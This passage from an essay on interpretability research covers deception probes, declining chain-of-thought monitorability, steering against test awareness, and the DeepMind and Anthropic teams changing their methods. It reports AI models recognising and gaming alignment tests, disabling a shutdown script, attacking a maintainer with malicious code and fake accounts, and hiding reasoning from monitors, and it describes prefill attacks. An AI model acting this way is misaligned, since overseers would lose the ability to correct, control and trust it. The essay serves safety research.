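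He proposed using probes as a first layer. When a probe fires, a more expensive check follows, such as having another language model read the chain of thought. This saves money and filters out false alarms, but the second check never runs on anything the probe misses. The probe therefore needs a low threshold for flagging, and developers need tests that do not depend on it.

To see how much a second test can add, suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive. One test misses 20% of the deceptive models and never raises a false alarm. A second test misses 30%.

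| Tests passed | Deceptive models among those that pass | Chance that a passing model is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| First test only | 20 of 920 | 2.2% |
| Both, if their misses are independent | 6 of 906 | 0.7% |
| Both, if the second misses everything the first misses | 20 of 920 | 2.2% |

The second test is worse than the first, but it cuts the remaining risk by more than two-thirds if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. Even an independent test that missed 60% of deceptive models would reduce the risk to 1.3%. Nanda's case for including interpretability in the portfolio is that it can add value without being the most accurate method, provided that its errors differ from those of the other methods.

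The same numbers show why he did not expect near-certainty. To bring the risk below 0.1%, the tests together would have to miss fewer than one of the 100 deceptive models. They would also have to fail independently, which is hard to ensure. A model that recognises when it is being tested could pass every behavioural test for that reason. A probe may share the weaknesses of behavioural tests if its only training examples of deception are ones that people caught by watching behaviour.

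Interpretability can also improve the behavioural tests. Researchers might use a steering vector to make a model act as though nobody is testing it. They might also check whether a model passed a test only because it recognised the test and held back. When debugging a model that keeps putting security flaws in important code, for example, researchers may use interpretability to find explanations that nobody had considered, which they can then check by other means. This makes an unreliable tool much safer to use, because researchers don't have to trust its output.

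Nanda thought people underrated how much they could do without looking inside a model. Overseers can question many copies of a model separately and compare their answers, edit its chain of thought, or set up situations that tempt it to reveal its intentions. He wrote that for early systems that are powerful but not superintelligent, interpretability was probably not his first choice, and monitoring the chain of thought looked like an easier win.

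### Objections and replies

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed with most of the post but objected to that preference. He thought it reasonably likely that the AIs most in need of control would reason in "neuralese", internal representations that people cannot read as they can English. In its research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned, Redwood had therefore mostly assumed that overseers could not monitor the chain of thought. Shlegeris also doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince other people that the model was deceptive, or help anyone use a model they already knew was scheming.

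Another commenter noted that control researchers usually distrust most of the behavioural methods on Nanda's list, because training may have taught a model to look good on them. They rely instead on showing that the AI cannot do certain things. Nanda agreed in principle, and said he had meant to list ideas that might work despite that training pressure. He placed some trust in the chain of thought because he thought a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down intermediate steps.

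Another objection is that even if nobody ever understands the last 0.1% of a model, researchers could run only the 99.9% they do understand, which would remove any deception hidden in the rest. A participant in the discussion replied that existing explanations captured perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they set out to explain. Nanda also worried that a part researchers seem to understand might carry more information than its description suggests. For example, the exact strength of a sparse autoencoder feature could convey information that the feature's label leaves out, and components that make sense individually could combine in unexpected ways. He put the chance that a superintelligence could hide something from its overseers this way at more than 0.1%, which alone would be enough to miss his 99.9% threshold. He still thought the proposal could plausibly help if researchers ever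 understood that much of a model.

Others pointed to probes that already worked well, including Apollo Research's linear probes for strategic deception, which one commenter said were 95–99% accurate. Nanda said his forecast already accounted for such results. He said he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations with new generations of models, though he thought they might reach that level on a well-studied model in a domain with a reasonable ground truth.

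High accuracy is also less reassuring when deception is rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive and a probe wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every deceptive response. A flag would therefore be weak evidence of deception, though the probe would still be useful as a first filter.

### Written reasoning became less informative in 2026

Nanda explained to 80,000 Hours why a chain of thought should be informative. A language model has perhaps 100 layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before it produces a word. Writing the word down and reading it back lets the model begin another round of steps. A hard task may need many rounds, which makes the text part of the computation, but the text can be misleading when the task is easy enough not to need them. In one study Nanda worked on, models sometimes gave contradictory answers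 when researchers reversed the order of a comparison, and wrote a plausible argument for each answer without mentioning the order.

Nanda and Shlegeris signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper that called monitoring a model's chain of thought promising but imperfect. Nanda guessed that it would stay valuable for another one to three years. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In a later post on whether models can control their reasoning, OpenAI still described that reasoning as generally easy to monitor.

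By September 2026 OpenAI was less confident. The *Safety overview* (2026) for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests under ordinary conditions, where nobody told Astra to evade monitoring. A second model read Astra's chain of thought and answered questions about what Astra had done. For instance, the researchers might add a hint to a problem and ask the second model whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. Astra scored below Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when its reasoning was longer. It remained in a few tests, and in some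 of those the researchers' change had influenced Astra's answer, but Astra gave a reason that seemed independent of the change.

Anthropic similarly found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its extended thinking, and took this as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes an earlier test of Claude Mythos Preview, in which researchers had the model continue work that already contained small acts of sabotage. When it continued the sabotage, its outputs were much more likely than those of earlier Claude models to depart from its written reasoning.

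How long the method will last depends on what caused the decline. Pachocki blamed three developments: models increasingly mix their reasoning with communication that developers have to supervise, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) described safety experts' alarm about another possible cause, a design called "recurrent depth" that is used in part of Astra. Some of the reasoning in this design never appears in words, much as Shlegeris had feared. According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI denied that the design caused the drop and attributed it to greater capability. The commentary called that explanation more worrying, because it would mean that monitoring gets worse with every stronger model, and argued that the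 method was unlikely to last another year without active improvement.

Nanda had expected such a decline, although it arrived near the early end of his range. His ranking of methods now looks less secure. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought still did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. But developers have more reason than they had in 2025 to want a signal that doesn't depend on what a model writes. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic found evidence that Mythos Preview had sometimes reasoned internally about how a grader would score it, with no trace of this in the written text. Pachocki likewise saw great value in combining chain-of-thought monitoring with activation monitoring. This strengthens the case for interpretability as part of a portfolio of methods, but it does not make interpretability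 more reliable, because activations do not become easier to read when the written reasoning becomes less informative.

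## Studies of frontier models and the DeepMind team's change of method

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to decide which work is worth doing if interpretability cannot offer a guarantee. Their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now picks problems by how much solving them would help artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Two investigations of commercial models illustrate this approach.

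### Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model. By Google DeepMind's account, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. More realistic tests would have been hard to build, partly because the model could recognise text written by a language model.

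A small team under Jack Lindsey at Anthropic changed the model's activations instead, using a steering vector. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's new approach, described how simple the method was:

1. Give the model two prompts, one along the lines of "you're in a test" and the other "you are talking to a real user", and record its activations for each.
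2. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. What the prompts have in common cancels out, and the remainder is a vector v that points from "real user" towards "test".
3. Run the alignment tests again while subtracting v from the model's activations. Each activation x becomes x − αv, where the number α sets how strong the change is.

Sonnet misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases with the vector subtracted. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although a year earlier the DeepMind team would have expected them to make this kind of steering easier.

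The vector may itself have caused some of the bad behaviour. Two prompts that differ in whether they mention a test also differ in other ways, and a vector made from one pair keeps all of those differences. Google DeepMind raises the possibility that the vector contained concepts related to misalignment and that Sonnet would never have misbehaved without it. The team doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check.

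Lindsey's experience shows why checking is difficult. Several vectors completely stopped the model from writing that it was in a test but did not lead it to blackmail, one of the behaviours the tests looked for. Those vectors may have suppressed the remarks and left the recognition intact. Alternatively, the vectors that did lead to blackmail may have done more than remove the recognition. An obvious control is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same size. If those also produced blackmail, the cause would be the disturbance rather than the model's lost awareness of the test. Searching for the vector that produces the most blackmail would also be a mistake, because the tests are meant to measure the misbehaviour rate.

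The 8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Sonnet would misbehave in real use, because the tests were contrived and the steering only partly removed the model's awareness that it was being tested. There is much stronger reason to doubt the original 0%, because the model had recognised the tests.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the shutdown script

The DeepMind team's own case began with a model that seemed to resist being switched off. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a list of maths problems in a computer terminal, running a command to fetch each one, when it was warned that the computer would shut down before it had finished the list. The model could disable the script that controlled the shutdown, and sometimes it did. Some models did this even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

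This looks like self-preservation, which many safety researchers expect from a misaligned AI. The team wanted to know whether the cause was self-preservation or something harmless. Methods that use a model's internals take a lot of resources to apply to a model of this size, so the researchers first read its chain of thought. They found that the model was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and sometimes gave priority to the problems. The team then rewrote the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute precedence. Gemini complied every time, and the team ended its investigation.

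Compliance alone would not have proved that the model was confused, because a model with a mild preference for staying switched on might also obey a firm order. The explanation is convincing because the written reasoning suggested it first, and the model's response to the new prompt then confirmed a prediction based on it. The case for confusion therefore depends on the written reasoning being informative, which was a safer assumption in 2025 than with the models of 2026.

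The result also did not hold for every model. In follow-up work, Palisade, an AI safety research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The DeepMind team could not inspect those models, but speculated that training on code had made them inclined to look for puzzles, and that a script blocking their task resembled one.

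### From "and" to "or"

Mechanistic interpretability, as Google DeepMind defines it, has to use a model's internals and also aim at explanation. Neither case meets both conditions. Anthropic used Sonnet's internals mainly to control the model, while the Gemini study explained behaviour without looking inside. The team used to require both conditions and now accepts either, which brings in three of the four kinds of work in this table:

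| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internals | Mechanistic interpretability, such as finding a circuit | Steering against evaluation awareness; probes that monitor for misuse |
| Uses inputs and outputs only | Reading the chain of thought; experiments with prompts | Standard machine learning (outside the team's scope) |

The team says that this work is no longer mechanistic interpretability and that the name doesn't matter. It thinks people trained in the field can still use their skills in working with activations and in testing explanations when nobody knows the right answer. The team used to think that looking inside a model was inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. It now thinks that either approach can mislead, and that rigour comes from trying to prove an explanation wrong.

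### North Stars and proxy tasks

The team starts by choosing a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. Because the models that matter most do not exist yet, the team also needs a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that measures progress towards the North Star. In this example, the proxy task could be to take a current model that behaves differently in tests and suppress the difference. The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success at it would convince them that they were closer to the North Star.

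Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang followed this pattern in a project the team supervised. Their North Star was to control what a model learns from training data containing misleading cues that nobody can remove, such as hints that the model is in training. Their proxy task was to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. Several ideas failed, but they succeeded by removing, during training, the parts of the activations that represented the unwanted concepts. This method could also prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

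Other projects start from curiosity and look for a task later. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model continued fairly well. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

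Nanda's team gives this sort of exploration a time limit, usually two weeks. Researchers then look for a task that confirms what they think they have found, and if they can't find one, they try something else. They may extend the limit once. The rule is meant to prevent efforts like the months the team spent on *Fact Finding*, although two weeks might have been too short to learn anything from that project.

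Researchers should try the simplest methods first on any project: prompting, steering, linear probes and reading the chain of thought. Another simple method is the prefill attack, which forces a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and lets it continue. This turned out to be the best available way to extract secrets from models trained to keep them. The team still wants new methods, but only for tasks where existing ones have failed.

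The team recommends starting with realistic models and behaviour. It sets a higher standard for work on toy models, very small language models and models with deliberately implanted faults, because their quirks may not carry over to frontier systems. Nanda's 2022 research agenda had encouraged newcomers to study small models. Research like his work on a modular addition network would now need a much better argument for its relevance to safety.

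Lindsey, by contrast, finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result but not much help in reaching it, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The Sonnet result began when his team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. So the leading example of pragmatic interpretability came out of curiosity, and the useful result followed. Google DeepMind acknowledges this and attributes the success of Lindsey's team partly to unusually good judgement and partly to early access to new frontier models, where there is a great deal left to find. Most researchers have no such access, so the example is weaker evidence about whether they should explore as freely.

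### Why the team turned away from complete reverse-engineering

The DeepMind team changed its method partly because models had become more interesting to study. Researchers had predicted for years that models would behave differently in tests, but had seen almost no examples before 2025. Now they could study this directly, along with apparent scheming and attempts to cheat at tasks. They had also become better at implanting hidden goals in models, which gave them a ground truth to check their findings against.

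The other reason was disappointment. The team saw real successes in the field, including the discovery that models sometimes plan ahead, but all of them had come from very incomplete understanding. Google DeepMind lists several obstacles to anything close to a complete account:

- **Superposition**, especially when a feature is spread over several layers.
- **Longer computations.** A modern model writes long chains of thought, uses tools and holds conversations. Each word it writes involves some chance and affects everything that follows, so explaining one pass through the network is no longer enough.
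- **Approximation error.** Larger sparse autoencoders keep finding new concepts in what smaller ones missed.
- **Self-repair.** When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment does not show clearly what the disabled part did.
- **Cost.** Researchers can build models that are easier to interpret, but there is no sign that this will become cheap enough for frontier models.

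Cammarata's 2026 essay disputes the first obstacle, but readable neurons would not remove the second or the fourth.

The team also wants its research to produce results within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to work that would help if AGI arrived in two to five years. It says it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away.

The team calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and cannot rule out that it would work with more time and money. The team does not say that this work should stop, but thinks the next researcher to enter the field would probably do more good on a task related to safety. Its most contentious demand is that ambitious work should also be judged by what it achieves on tasks. The team acknowledges that, strictly speaking, it is giving up on the goal of complete reverse-engineering.

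### Ngo on fundamental science

Richard Ngo, who had defended interpretability as basic science in 2023, objected in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. He thought that reasoning about impact and ten-year benefits would itself steer people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have said how their theories would change the world, especially before they had them. More specifically, he worried that a project to stop models acting differently in tests might drift from fixing the models to producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

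Rohin Shah disagreed. He argued that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that methods such as chain-of-thought monitoring and AI control could prevent a catastrophe without a fundamental theory of intelligence. Ngo replied that this would require some luck. He preferred research that could reveal something basic about intelligence, and whose success people would know about in advance.

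The DeepMind team accepts part of the objection. It says that undirected work may lead to the most important discoveries, that some of the field should pursue it, and that the team's own members disagree about how much to do. But it thinks researchers already do too much because they enjoy it. Newton and Darwin are also a selective sample, since curious people who found nothing are mostly forgotten. Their example supports keeping some researchers on fundamental questions, but it doesn't show how many, which is what Ngo and the team disagree about.

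### Gao's case for the ambitious goal

Four days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team published a personal reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compared studying a model through its behaviour to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading. A debugger shows the program's internal state and can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also argued that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters if AGI looks very different from today's models.

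Gao agreed with the DeepMind team that research needs feedback, but thought ambitious work already had it. For example, researchers can write an explanation of when a feature is active, use it to predict the feature's activations, and replace the real activations in the model with the predictions. If the explanation is right, the model should work as well as before. Gao reported that every existing technique scored zero on the strictest tests of this kind, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. Goodfire's experiments with neuron descriptions in November 2026 used a related test and achieved scores noticeably above zero, though only for strong activations.

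Gao compared circuits to show evidence of progress. In 2022 the "IOI" paper explained how a small language model works out which of two people a sentence refers to. The circuit it described contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. By late 2025, Gao and colleagues could explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this by training new models with very few connections, so the two results are not fully comparable. Even in those models, neurons picked at random were much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Gao's next target was a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

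These measures show whether an explanation is accurate, which is more than the DeepMind team learned from reconstruction error, but not whether it would help anyone catch a dangerous model. Gao expects that benefit to come later, once researchers have learned from small models how to understand larger ones.

One commenter thought full understanding was unattainable because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold. Even answering a single question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The commenter asked why ambitious research shouldn't be called pragmatic if it settles for explanations that are only more reliable than others. Another commenter defended Gao by citing Nanda's 2022 worry that training against interpretability tools would break them, which a deeper understanding might withstand better. But this commenter had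 in mind research that could produce results after ten years, perhaps with a lot of work by AI systems, while the DeepMind team gives most weight to a shorter period.

### When the proxy becomes the target

A proxy task can also mislead. The Google DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now", which could get a perfect score on a badly chosen test yet miss every strategic lie. The team recommends that researchers keep looking for flaws in their own results and replace any task that no longer measures progress toward the North Star.

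*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later critique, argues that the damage is more serious because interpretability methods take more resources than black-box methods and must compete with them on the same tasks. Research then survives if it wins the comparison, whether or not it explains anything. The DeepMind team would reply that a task can test understanding directly. Its members had claimed, for example, that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. If so, removing the direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, which anyone can check. This is a good answer for claims that lead to a clear prediction, but a weaker one for early work, when nobody yet knows what to predict.

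Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the opposite complaint, that the change came too late. He thanked Nanda for announcing it openly when "most people pivot quietly". But he thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable, and said he had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda, because he doubted it would work. He blamed the field's long dominance partly on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah. His early scepticism deserves some credit, although the field also produced the probes and steering methods that the DeepMind team now recommends.

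### Anthropic changes its priorities in 2026

Nanda has kept to the pragmatic approach. An undated profile, *Neel Nanda*, by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes him as having become, since mid-2024, more pessimistic about ambitious work and more optimistic about pragmatic work. He does less basic science than before. His team's aims now include monitoring deployed systems for harmful behaviour, a task for which he had recommended linear probes.

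A year after the DeepMind post, Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar change. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

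Lindsey's leading reasons concern what safety work now needs. Models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. That makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Models have also attacked real people and systems with cyber exploits and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why and explain it to the public.

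Such investigations can be harder than the Gemini case. During a July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Clarifying the prompt had been enough to explain Gemini's behaviour, but here it ruled out one simple explanation without identifying the cause.

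*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's newer tools for finding information that a model doesn't state in its output. The method trains two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the descriptions to find cases in which the model had recognised a test without stating this in its output. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents did better with this tool than without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The DeepMind team had doubted the 2025 auditing experiment because the investigators had that data.

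The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, but this does not guarantee that the descriptions are true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the tool can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods.

The DeepMind team's method drew on Lindsey's work, and Lindsey commented on a draft of the post, so Anthropic's change is not independent support for that method. Still, two of the leading teams that had pursued complete reverse-engineering have given priority to something else. Anthropic continues to do basic research on how models think and how what they learn in training carries over to new situations. In July 2026, for example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) reported that models keep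 a small set of internal representations that they can put into words and use flexibly in reasoning, while much more processing goes on automatically. This research still aims to understand how models work, but it does not require explaining every neuron.
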